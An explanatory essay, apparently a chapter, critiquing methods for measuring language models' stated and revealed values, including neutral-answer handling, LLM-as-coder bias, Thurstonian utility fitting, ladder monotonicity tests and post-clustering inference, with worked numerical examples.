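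Dropping neutral answers can hide contradictions between a model's stated answers and its choices. Suppose a researcher compares the two on 100 questions. When she allows neutral answers, the model takes a side on 40 questions, and 36 of those answers match its choices. When she forces it to take a side on the other 60, 30 match. Agreement is 90% if she drops the neutral answers and 66% if she forces an answer to every question.

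Two different models could produce these numbers. The first has no view on the 60 questions and answers them at random, so dropping them removes noise. The second gives the same forced answer every time but reliably acts against it on 30 of the questions, so dropping all 60 hides 30 stable contradictions. Rewording the forced questions would distinguish the two models, because only the first model's answers would change. *Mind the Gap* reports only the overall correlations, so readers can't tell which model its results resemble.

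"Depends" may also be an accurate answer, as when a model puts honesty first in hospitals and privacy first in schools. Dropping that answer removes a pair of values whose order changes with context, and a test of stable values is meant to detect such changes. A researcher could check whether the answer is accurate by testing whether the model's choices vary more between dilemmas for pairs it marked "Depends" than for other pairs.

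The correlation of 0.7 therefore supports the narrow claim that when Llama-3.1-405B states a priority in the abstract, its choices tend to match it. It doesn't cover the many comparisons the filter removed. Even the most decisive of the 24 models gave neutral answers to 48.2% of the stated questions.

The near-zero correlations in the last row are hard to interpret for the opposite reason, because so few answers were left to analyze. The researchers excluded models that gave more than 99% neutral answers. A model with 98% would still be included, and its ranking of 16 values would rest on about 60 decisive choices from the 3,000 dilemmas. Rankings based on so little data are mostly noise, which pulls correlations towards zero even if the model has firm priorities. Some negative correlations are also to be expected by chance, since correlations between random orderings of 16 values have a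 standard deviation of about 0.26.

Researchers can count a neutral answer as half a win for each value, as chess ratings do with a draw, instead of forcing a choice or discarding neutral answers. In this invented example, the way they handle neutral answers determines which value ranks first.

| Value | Wins | Losses | Neutral | Win share, neutral answers dropped | Win share, neutral answers as half a win |
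|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 8 | 2 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Privacy | 20 | 8 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Honesty wins most of the few comparisons in which the model picks a side, but privacy wins more often overall. Either result could reasonably be what "higher priority" means. Counting a neutral answer as half a win for each value also weakens the argument that keeping neutral answers makes ranking impossible, because ties are widespread only when nearly every answer is neutral.

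Models sometimes give neutral answers even when the prompt demands a choice. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 84% of their general questions. They left it out of their comparison of stated and revealed preferences, which covered only GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Chiu and colleagues had obtained a full stated ranking from the same Claude model with different prompts. Excluding Claude was reasonable because it had stated so few preferences, but the published averages therefore describe only models that state a preference.

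A researcher can at least show how much refusals could change the result. Suppose a model's two sets of answers match on 72 of 80 dilemmas, and it refuses another 20. Agreement is 90% on the dilemmas it answered. Across all 100, agreement could range from 72%, if none of the missing answers would have matched, to 92%, if all of them would have.

### From short answers to long ones

A multiple-choice answer needs little interpretation, but people often want longer replies from a model. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared the values inferred from short and long answers that five families of small models gave. For the short answers, each model chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. The dataset already listed the values behind each action, from a set of 301. For the long answers, each model was asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting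 with those that reflected its strongest values. GPT-4o then picked out the arguments and matched each with values from the same set. A value scored higher the earlier it first appeared.

The two sets of values correlated only weakly. Further training to follow instructions and human preferences improved the match modestly. However, the researchers had changed the measuring method along with the length of the answer. They inferred one set of values from choices and the other from the order of arguments, with labels from different sources. The position score averages only over replies that mention the value, so a value that comes first in the only reply that mentions it outranks one that comes second in every reply.

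Comparing the long answers with each other avoids most of these problems, because GPT-4o coded all of them by the same scoring rule. The values from 10- and 20-argument replies still matched each other better than either matched the values from 5-argument replies. This is better evidence that the format changes which values a model expresses. Some of the mismatch is noise, since one model's values (olmo-7b's) came out in a quite different order when the researchers sampled the same prompt again. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent.

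### Who assigns the value label

One choice can count towards many values. In one of the everyday dilemmas, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. The dataset links disclosure to honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love, and silence to self, independence and privacy. A model that chooses disclosure is counted as supporting all six values, even if honesty alone would have led it to the same choice.

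An experiment in *Mind the Gap* may have run into this problem. The researchers gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction and told it to choose the action backed by the higher-ranked value. The match between stated and revealed rankings rarely improved, and for many models it worsened. The models may have been bad at applying a list of 16 priorities. But a model could also follow the list faithfully and still score badly if it linked the actions to different values than the annotating model did.

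People also disagree about value labels. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) had 12 people label 1,000 short Russian texts, each with one of ten basic values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Two people read each text, and they chose the same value 62.4% of the time. At least one of them supported the label that two language models had agreed on for 95.0% of texts, but both did for only 61.1%. A paper could truthfully quote either figure as evidence that people endorse its labels.

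Researchers often use a language model as the coder because it can label thousands of answers cheaply. Its errors can create false differences between settings if they are more common in some settings than in others. Errors that were the same everywhere would mostly make real differences harder to see. Suppose the tested model protects someone's privacy in 60% of dilemmas in both hospitals and schools. The coder recognises this as privacy 90% of the time in schools but only 70% of the time in hospitals, where it labels the rest as obedience. Privacy then appears to win 54% of school dilemmas and 42% of hospital dilemmas, although the tested model chose it equally often in both.

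Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They used 18 models to relabel texts for 37 tasks from published social science research, then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They compared each result with the one from human labels. The best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%, close to the 53% that random labels would give. GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference for 26% of the hypotheses that showed none under human labels. Where human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time.

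A researcher who tries several coders can usually find one that gives a significant difference where human labels show none. At least one combination of model and prompt did so for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference under human labels. Limiting the choice to the seven best models only lowered this to 69.7%, so a strong coder doesn't guarantee a reliable result.

Baumann and colleagues treated the human-labelled result as the truth when calculating these rates. But a non-significant result can miss a small real difference, so some of the "false positives" may be correct. Their tasks involved political and social texts rather than a model's moral choices, but the same risk should apply to tests of AI values. Researchers there also compare groups of labelled texts, and the categories are at least as open to dispute.

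Coders with similar accuracy can still produce different value profiles. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models judge whether answers to 600 questions were correct. Design choices rarely affected the judges' accuracy but strongly affected their leniency, meaning how readily they accepted an answer. Detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. In a test of values, a lenient coder would find honesty in many more answers than a strict one.

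### Coders that know too much

A coder that sees a model's earlier answers, or their labels, may make the model look more consistent than it is. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, they added a note that the text was a revision and included a low earlier score, which they had drawn at random. The note lowered the average score for seven models, by as much as 0.71 points. Warning the models to disregard the note did not reduce the effect. In a separate test on company data with human labels, they supplied a wrong earlier label, which turned 10.18% of correct judgements into errors.

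This could inflate a consistency score. Suppose a model expresses the same value in both versions of a dilemma, one set in a hospital and one in a school, in 60% of matched pairs. If the coder sees the hospital label first and copies it to the school answer in a tenth of the pairs that should get different labels, measured agreement rises to 64%. Knowing the hypothesis could also bias a coder toward agreement, although Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test that. A careful researcher would have the coder label each answer separately, without seeing the hypothesis, the earlier labels or the model's name.

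The problem is worse when a model codes its own output. In *VALCON*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to write example answers that comply with or violate 158 value principles. Each model then judged its own examples in a new conversation. The consistency score is the share of examples for which this judgment matched what the model had set out to write.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 90.20%, but only 9.68% of its examples were meant to be violations, so a program that always printed "compliant" would have scored 90.32%. Wu and colleagues also report a balanced score, which gives compliant and violating examples equal weight. On that measure Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 50.92%, and the program would have scored 50%. The larger Qwen3-14B scored 93.49% on the original measure and 67.55% on the balanced one. Those two figures imply that it recognised about 99% of its compliant examples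 but only 36% of its intended violations.

Low scores can also mislead. In a blind audit of 200 disagreements, 82% arose because the model had not written what the researchers requested, such as when it gave a harmless answer instead of a violation. Its judgement of those examples was reasonable. Only 15% arose because it misjudged an example that fitted its label. The researchers had also banned violence, illegal content and privacy violations from the examples, which may have made some principles hard to violate on request.

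If a model misunderstands a principle in the same way when it writes examples and when it judges them, every example counts as consistent and the model scores high. The score reflects some consistency, but it doesn't show that the model holds the value named in the principle.

Wu and colleagues also used self-agreement to decide which examples to keep. For a set of clear-cut cases, they kept only examples on which the model that wrote them agreed with itself and reported at least 95% confidence. Llama-3-8B, which wrote none of the examples, labelled 99.63% of them correctly. For a set of hard cases, they started with examples on which models had disagreed with themselves and kept those that three strong models labelled the same way. Llama-3-8B labelled 81.38% of these correctly. The paper describes the sets as easy and hard, but a researcher who published only one could make the same model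 look almost perfect or clearly flawed.

### Why agreement between coders is not enough

Researchers commonly defend their labels by showing that two coders agree. Cohen's kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement. Its formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). Suppose two coders each label 90 of 100 answers "care" and agree on 88 of the 100. They would agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or only 0.33.

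A high kappa shows that the coders apply the labels in the same way, but not that the labels are valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure. If both coders are instructed to count every refusal to share medical information as obedience, they can agree perfectly and still mislabel every refusal for which privacy was the better label.

Model coders may also share biases. Smith, Ho and Laux (2026), in *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics*, had five models sort song lyrics into 16 categories based on four traits, such as self-esteem and seeking recognition. All five used the same category most often, which could reflect the songs or a shared bias. Each model agreed with itself more than the models agreed with one another. For self-esteem, kappa was between 0.717 and 0.826 when a model repeated its coding, but about 0.61 across models.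 A researcher who checks reliability by running one model twice will therefore overestimate how closely a different model would match her labels.

Smith and colleagues also compared two models after keeping only the songs on which each had given the same code at least twice. Kappa for self-esteem rose to 0.816. Comparing two models instead of five may account for some of the increase, but the filter also favours songs that are easy to code. Dropping dilemmas on which a model's answers differ has the same effect.

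Baumann and colleagues found no relationship between how well human coders agreed on a task and how often model coders led to wrong conclusions. This is weaker evidence than it seems because they had removed the texts on which people disagreed. The average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.91, with little variation in agreement across tasks, so a relationship would have been hard to detect.

In the preregistered study *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) combined 11 models with different prompts and scoring methods to create 880 raters, then used them to rate depression in 189 interviews. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained 10.5%. Each rater's scores for the eight symptoms tended to fit together, with a median internal consistency of 0.91 out of a maximum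 of 1. But a rater's consistency had almost no correlation (0.02) with how well it identified the people who had reported depression on a standard questionnaire.

Agreement between a rater's own scores before and after Lin reworded the instructions was more informative, because it correlated with the rater's accuracy at 0.71, and at 0.67 in a second set of interviews. Lin could check accuracy only because the participants had completed the questionnaire, which was independent of the ratings. Researchers have no such questionnaire for a language model's values. The nearest substitute is the model's behavior, which a coder often has to label too.

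## Fitting one ranking to a model's choices

Researchers can study a model's preferences without assigning any value labels. They ask the model which of two outcomes it prefers, repeat the question for thousands of pairs, and check whether one ranking of the outcomes accounts for its choices. Mazeika and colleagues used this method to argue that language models have coherent values, and that more capable models have more coherent ones. They tested each ranking on choices they had not used to build it, so their evidence avoids the simplest kind of circularity.

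### How the method works

The researchers compiled 500 one-sentence outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt described two of them and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and the model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

The order in which two options are presented can decide which one a model chooses. GPT-4o answered "A" when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, whichever option came first. It reliably took the money when the sum rose to $10,000, and the car when the sum fell to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the repeated "A" as an expression of indifference, and averaging over both orders turns it into a 50–50 preference. Averaging also made their predictions more accurate for many models. That doesn't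 prove their interpretation, because averaging would also help if a habit of answering "A" were overriding a weak preference.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assumes that the value of an outcome, called its utility, varies from one choice to the next around a fixed mean. If outcome x has mean μₓ and variance σₓ², the probability of choosing x over y is

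P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Suppose the means are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5. The model should then choose x with probability Φ(0.6), or 73% of the time. If both variances were 0.18, it would be Φ(1.0), or 84%. The fitting procedure adjusts all 500 means and 500 variances until the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible.

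The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the researchers used 8,965 of them (about 7%) for fitting. They started with random pairs, then concentrated on pairs whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. To score the ranking, they drew other pairs at random and counted how often the model preferred the outcome with the higher mean estimated utility.

### The case for coherent preferences

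GPT-4o's ranking predicted 92.0% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for a ranking fitted to random answers. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, so that no ranking can fit all three choices. They reported a rate below 1% for the largest models. GPT-4o's rate works out to about 2.5%, compared with about 33% for random answers.

Testing on held-out pairs matters because a ranking can fit even random choices well. Suppose a model chooses by coin flip between three outcomes, once for each of the three pairs. Six of the eight possible sets of answers fit a ranking perfectly. The other two are cycles, for which the best ranking matches two of the three answers. A researcher who scored her ranking on the same answers she used to fit it would get 92% on average, the same as GPT-4o's score, but she would average only 50% on fresh coin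 flips.

The random baseline also helps interpret the paper's measure of decisiveness. On an average pair, GPT-4o gave its more common answer 90.3% of the time. Random answers score 58.7% rather than 50%, because 20 coin flips rarely split evenly.

A philosophical objection is that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs for this argument. It isn't literally true for a fixed list of outcomes, since no utility function fits a cycle, but a theorist can remove the cycle by describing the outcomes more finely. If a model prefers money to a car, a car to a holiday and a holiday to money, the theorist can treat "a car when the alternative is money" and "a car when the alternative is a holiday" as different outcomes. Her utilities then no longer predict anything about a new pair.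 Mazeika and colleagues couldn't do this, because each outcome kept the same mean utility in every pair. Their held-out score is therefore an answer to the objection for the 500 outcomes they tested, but Ajayi and colleagues want to know whether the preferences extend to new cases.

### What the researcher holds out

A researcher can hold out several kinds of data, and each tests a different kind of prediction.

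| What is new in the test | What a correct prediction shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | The model repeats its choices | Asking about the same pairs again |
| Pairs | Its choices among known outcomes fit together | The 92.0% for GPT-4o |
| Outcomes | Its preferences extend beyond the original list | Gambles, or improved versions of an outcome |
| Formats | Its preferences don't depend on one kind of question | Translations, or open questions |
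| Kinds of behaviour | The ranking predicts what the model does | The quality of its work |

Wide gaps between outcomes make most random pairs easy to predict, just as they kept Trhlik and colleagues' rank correlations high. Suppose a model sorts the 500 outcomes into six roughly equal levels, from disasters to great benefits, and always prefers the higher level but chooses at random within a level. About 83% of random pairs span two levels. A ranking would correctly predict all of those and half of the rest, for an accuracy of about 92%. Fewer than 1% of triples would form a cycle. GPT-4o may well be more orderly than this imaginary model, but its overall accuracy can't show that, though its accuracy on pairs with similar utilities could.

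Close comparisons matter for the paper's finding that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives, and found the numbers at which two curves reach the same utility. If both curves have slope a, the exchange rate is e^(g/a), where g is the gap in utility between them. With a slope of 0.3, a gap of 0.69 gives a rate of 10, and half that gap gives a rate of about 3. A modest error in the utilities can therefore produce a large error in the rate. Mazeika and colleagues also left out any item whose curve fitted poorly, which makes the published rates look more orderly than the full set. The question format also affects the result, since GPT-4o valued all countries equally when Khan and colleagues offered it a neutral option.

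Besides testing new pairs, Mazeika and colleagues asked models to value gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100, and compared the answers with the average utility of the possible results. The two were closer in more capable models. They also refitted the rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after translating the questions into six languages, adding typos, rewording the questions and relabelling the options. The resulting utilities correlated strongly, although wide gaps between outcomes would also raise these correlations. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

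A change of format can matter more when the answers are amounts of money. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. If a model's answers are $300 for one flight and $250 for another, its answer should be $50 when it is asked directly how much cheaper the second must be for the person to be indifferent between them. The researchers found large mismatches between answers to the two kinds of question, and averaging more replies would not remove them. These were judgements about someone else's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about a model's own values.

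*The Staircase of Ethics* (Wu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) varied the situation by giving nine models 3,302 dilemmas that escalated over five steps. Most models kept roughly the same order of values, with care first and loyalty last, but the strength of their preferences changed. On a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, Gemini's preference for fairness rose from 0.026 to 0.182. The paper describes such changes as significant shifts in value preferences, but a researcher who compared only the rankings could have called the same results stable. Some of the stability may be due to each prompt including the model's own earlier choices.

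### Testing improved versions of an outcome

If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer a better version of A to B. To test this, Ajayi and colleagues turned outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list into seven-step ladders. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each outcome, with the original in the middle. MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, a presentation by the lab that ran the study, includes a ladder for ten minutes of human happiness. The lowest step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest is happiness more intense than the person has ever felt.

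The researchers tested ten models in 16 configurations, running six of the models with and without reasoning. Each model compared the steps of a ladder with one another and with 30 fixed outcomes, such as saving an alligator from death, with 20 trials for each comparison. The 100 ladders produced 3,000 curves per configuration, each showing how often the model chose each of a ladder's seven steps over one fixed outcome. The curve should never fall as the steps improve. When GLM-4.5 Hybrid weighed happiness against the alligator, its curve fell twice, between the third and fourth steps and between the sixth and seventh.

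| Score | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within ladders | How often the model prefers the higher of two steps | 97.3% |
| Isotonic R² | How closely a curve that only rises, or only falls, fits the seven win rates | 0.932 |
| Trend test | Share of curves with a statistically significant rise | 77.2% |
| Strict monotonicity | Share of curves that never fall | 59.5% |

The same answers can produce very different scores depending on the measure. Suppose the seven win rates are 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.45, 0.75 and 0.90. The curve fails the strict test because of the drop from 0.50 to 0.45, a difference of one answer in 20, but its isotonic R² is 0.997.

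A curve also fails if it falls at any of its six steps. If each step had a 92% chance of not falling, independently of the others, the whole curve would pass 0.92⁶ = 61% of the time. An average of 59.5% is therefore compatible with models getting more than nine steps in ten right, and it doesn't contradict the 92.0% that Mazeika and colleagues reported for single pairs.

### How a strict test can create inconsistency

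Sampling noise alone can make a consistent model fail. Suppose a model's true probability of choosing the ladder option rises evenly from 0.2 at the lowest step to 0.8 at the highest. With 20 independent trials per step, its observed win rates would rise without a dip only about 19% of the time, compared with more than 90% with 200 trials per step.

Noise probably had a smaller effect in the actual study. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1, where answers vary little. They describe a resampling check that could help separate noise from real reversals, but they don't report its results. They argue that noise would have spread failures evenly across topics, whereas models failed most often on religion and personal freedom. However, noise causes more dips where two options are close in value, so the failures it causes need not be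 spread evenly. The final set also contained only one ladder on religion and three on personal freedom. Ford and colleagues draw a similar lesson from research on people, where gross violations of transitivity were rare once psychologists allowed for noisy answers.

The strict test also treats two kinds of indifference differently. A program that always prints "A" chooses the ladder option in exactly half of the trials at every step, because the researchers reverse the order of the options in half of them. Its curve is flat, so it passes every time. A program that answers by coin flip is equally indifferent but would pass only about once in 500 tries.

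Opus 4.6 with reasoning on passed the strict test most often, at 80.1%, but flat curves may have raised its score. Only 58.0% of its curves rose significantly, the lowest share of any configuration. A flat curve isn't necessarily a fault, since a model may always prefer saving a life to a personal gift, however good the gift. But it provides little evidence about whether the model can keep close comparisons in order.

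GLM-4.5 Base, which hasn't been trained to act as an assistant, had the lowest strict score, 10.1%, but an isotonic R² of 0.964. Ajayi and colleagues attribute this combination to a strong trend in the wrong direction, but their own trend test found a significant rise in 87.4% of its curves. The low strict score may instead come from their use of the model's output probabilities rather than counts of its replies. Such probabilities almost never tie, so even the smallest dip makes a curve fail. The 97.3% accuracy within ladders doesn't include this model, and without it the strict average is 62.8%.

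The 97.3% may be too high. The researchers began with 146 ladders and kept the 100 whose seven steps GPT-5.5 ranked exactly as intended in all three checks. This sensibly removed ladders with no clear order, but it probably also raised the tested models' accuracy, since models trained on similar text are likely to make mistakes on the same ladders. This is an inference, because the paper gives no results for the 46 ladders it dropped. If the tested models had ordered 80% of the pairs in those ladders correctly, their accuracy on the full set would have been 91.8%.

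The checks also left some doubt about the ladders that were kept. GPT-5.5 judged whether each step changed only the intended property, and only nine of the original 146 ladders clearly passed at every step. The researchers dropped 22 clear failures and kept the inconclusive ladders if they passed the other checks, so at least 91 of the final 100 contain a step that did not clearly pass. In the happiness ladder, the fourth step is the original outcome, a bare statement that a human is happy, while the steps on either side describe the feeling in detail. If a model favours fuller descriptions, its curve could dip at the fourth step for that reason alone, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid's curve did dip there.

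Some of the reversals are probably real. If a model reliably prefers a better outcome to a worse one, but chooses the worse one more often when each is paired with the same alternative, no single ranking fits its choices. Ladders reveal these conflicts because they include similar outcomes, which random triples seldom do. The study gives good reason to doubt that models rank similar outcomes consistently, but 59.5% is a poor estimate of how often they do.

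Ajayi and colleagues also found strong evidence of regularity. They fitted a statistical model to 80% of the comparisons and used it to predict the rest from the ladder step and the fixed outcome. Its average AUC, the chance that the prediction is higher for a trial in which the AI model chose the ladder option than for one in which it did not, was 91.8%. When they shuffled the steps, the AUC fell to 66.4%. It stayed above 50% because the AI model chose some fixed outcomes more often than others, whatever the step.

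The study offers little support for the claim that coherence grows with capability. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed the strict test 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised all three rates, to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Mazeika and colleagues compared many more models and found that held-out accuracy rose with general knowledge. The two studies used different scores, so the larger models could be better at predicting easy pairs but no better at close ones.

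### From choices to work

Zhou and Ackerman used a writing competition to test a new kind of behaviour, whether models do better work when a sponsor has promised to fund an outcome they prefer. The outcomes came from four sets: people saved, grouped by religion; people saved, grouped by nationality; animals saved, grouped by species; and political policies. Held-out accuracy averaged 0.944 and was at least 0.889 for each of the 28 combinations of model and outcome set.

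The rankings were also orderly when outcomes differed only in the number saved. Within a single religion, nationality or species, the rank correlation between that number and the fitted utility averaged 0.9998. Ajayi and colleagues had excluded outcomes that differed only in quantity, so models may order amounts more reliably than degrees of quality. However, Zhou and Ackerman checked fitted utilities, which smooth out noise in individual choices. A strict test of the raw choices might have shown a less consistent order.

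Each comparison paired one outcome from the top third of a model's ranking with one from the bottom third. The model did the same writing task twice, with only the funded outcome changed. Three other models judged the two pieces in both orders without knowing what the sponsor would fund. Pieces written for preferred outcomes had a win rate of 51.2% (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and the advantage was not significant for any of the 28 combinations of model and task. A plain instruction to try hard improved the work significantly in 25 of the 28.

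More than half of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and less preferred outcomes ended in ties, which the researchers excluded. Counting each tie as half a win would bring the result even closer to 50%. The confidence interval does not rule out a small effect, but pairs with a larger gap in utility did not produce a reliably larger advantage. The essays were no better when the prompt offered to save 1,000 people than when it offered no outcome. Letting the models reason before writing did not change the result.

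The researchers also ran tests that did not rely on judges' opinions of quality. Models solved 57.7% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench when a preferred outcome was at stake, 59.5% when a less preferred one was, and 57.3% with no incentive.

Models produced worse work when the sponsor would fund something harmful, which complicates the conclusion that outcomes don't motivate them. Even after the researchers removed refusals, this work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work written with no outcome at stake. The researchers had chosen the harmful causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, not because the models ranked them low, so the drop could be a mild form of refusal. It still shows that the funded outcome can affect the quality of the work, so the lack of an effect for ranked outcomes can't be due to models ignoring that part of the prompt.

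Preferences may predict other behaviour better. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. Giving advice and refusing requests are more like the original choices than writing an essay is, because the model is again deciding what to favour.

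## Grouping values into clusters and taxonomies

A ranking of outcomes shows what a model tends to choose, but not which values underlie the choices. Researchers who want to identify those values can end up with thousands of labels, so they merge similar ones into broader categories. How they group the labels affects how consistent a model looks.

### Broad labels make answers agree

Suppose a model corrects a wrong dose in a hospital dilemma, and a coder labels the value behind its answer "accuracy". In the matching school dilemma, the model tells a parent that her son's essay is poor, and the coder labels the value "candour". Under these labels, the two answers count as inconsistent. If the researcher merges both labels into "honesty", the same answers count as consistent.

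Merging two labels may be right if the coder uses them interchangeably, because the disagreement is then only about wording. But a model can be careful about facts and still reluctant to give bad news, and the broad label hides that difference.

Broad labels also match more often by chance. With k equally common labels, two random labels match 1/k of the time. The last two columns of the table describe a hypothetical model that expresses the same value in 40% of matched pairs and gets two random labels in the rest.

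| Equally common labels | Chance agreement | The model's percent agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 41% | 0.40 |
| 16 | 6% | 44% | 0.40 |
| 4 | 25% | 55% | 0.40 |

Percent agreement rises by 14 points although the model is no more consistent. Kappa, which corrects for chance, stays the same.

Kappa doesn't protect against a researcher choosing the categories after seeing the answers. Suppose she has 40 pairs of answers, and every label is drawn at random from a list of 100, so hardly any pairs match. She then merges the two labels in every mismatched pair, so all 40 pairs agree and kappa is 1.00. Each merge removes at most one category, so she still has at least 60, and her list doesn't look suspiciously broad. On new pairs, the same categories would produce agreement of about 5% or less on average. Few researchers would merge labels with unrelated meanings, which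 limits how far this can go in practice, but merging "accuracy" and "candour" would probably go unnoticed.

### Clusters always look separate

Many researchers let an algorithm form the groups. With k-means, a common choice, the researcher chooses the number of groups. The algorithm picks a centre for each group, assigns every item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It returns the requested number of groups even if the data contain no distinct groups.

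The groups will differ even if the data come from a single population. Suppose a model's honesty scores on 100 dilemmas follow one bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the researcher splits them at the median. The averages of the two halves will be about 1.60 apart, and the standard deviation within each half will be about 0.60. The halves therefore differ by about 2.6 within-group standard deviations. An ordinary t-test would give a t of about 13, when about 2 is enough for significance.

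*Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) describes this problem as clustering that "artificially enforces the differences", and links it to the double dipping that neuroscientists found in brain imaging. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated data with no real clusters and found that ordinary 90% confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters included the true difference only 37% of the time. When the real clusters were far apart, the intervals included it 91% of the time, because the algorithm found nearly the same clusters in every dataset.

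A clustering algorithm can find some real groups and still produce clusters that aren't real. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) gives an example in which the data contain two true groups but the researcher sets k-means to find three. The algorithm splits one true group in half, and the halves have very different averages in the sample even though they come from the same population.

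### Tests that allow for the clustering

Finding clusters in one half of the data and testing them in the other does not always fix the problem. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) simulated data with no clusters, grouped the training half, assigned each test point to one of the resulting clusters, and compared the clusters in the test half. The ordinary test still produced far too many false positives.

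If the researcher draws 100 new scores from the same bell curve and splits them at the median of her first 100, the new halves will also differ by about 2.6 standard deviations. This is because she has used the new scores both to assign each dilemma to a group and to test the difference between the groups.

A researcher can split dilemmas into groups and test whether the groups differ if she assigns them without using the scores she tests. For example, she can group the dilemmas by the model's answers in one run, keep every dilemma in its group, and compare the groups in a fresh run. If the original differences were only random variation between runs, the gap between groups in the fresh run will average zero. If the gap persists, the dilemmas do differ, but they may still lie along a continuum rather than form distinct clusters.

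A researcher who can't collect a second run can sometimes use data thinning, which makes two copies of her data by adding random noise to one and subtracting the same noise from the other. If a measurement X has bell-shaped noise of known variance σ², and the added noise E has the same variance, the covariance of X + E and X − E is σ² − σ² = 0, so the copies are independent. She can then find clusters in one copy and test them in the other. *Exact Selective Inference for Spectral Clustering via Piecewise-Constant Graph Perturbation* (2026) points out that this test is valid only for the clusters in the noisier copy, which may not be the ones she reports.

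Selective inference tests the reported clusters themselves. Gao and colleagues consider only datasets in which the algorithm would have found the same two clusters, and ask how often the gap between the cluster averages would be at least as large as the observed gap if the true difference were zero. In one of their examples, the averages are 4 units apart, and the algorithm would find the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more, so the test compares 4 only with distances in that range. An ordinary test compares it with all distances from zero upwards, which makes 4 look more surprising than it is. Chen and Witten extended the method to k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022). These tests can miss real differences, especially when the researcher has to estimate the noise from the same data.

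*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes another approach, which is to run the whole pipeline on a null model with only one group and see how large a difference it produces. The review also warns that correcting the final test is not enough if the researcher chose the features, the number of groups or the mergers after looking at the data. *Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference* (2026) extends selective inference to pipelines with several such steps. However, nobody can write an equation for a person's judgement that two labels mean the same thing, so people who merge labels by hand should do it before seeing the results.

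### Comparing part of the data with the whole

Khan and colleagues used clustering to test whether answers on a few cultural dimensions predict answers on the rest. They asked five models to complete a 24-question survey as people from 65 countries would. The survey scores each country on six dimensions, such as individualism and uncertainty avoidance. They grouped the countries with k-means using all six dimensions, then repeated the grouping with every smaller set of dimensions.

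The adjusted Rand index measured how closely each new grouping matched the original. It is based on the number of country pairs that both groupings put together or both keep apart, adjusted so that identical groupings score 1 and random ones average 0. Scores were near chance when the groupings used few dimensions and rose above 0.8 when they used most of them. Data from human respondents showed the same pattern.

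The choice of dimensions strongly affected the match with the original grouping. For the models, sets with uncertainty avoidance matched it better, and sets with long-term orientation matched it worse. For the human data, indulgence improved the match most and masculinity reduced it most.

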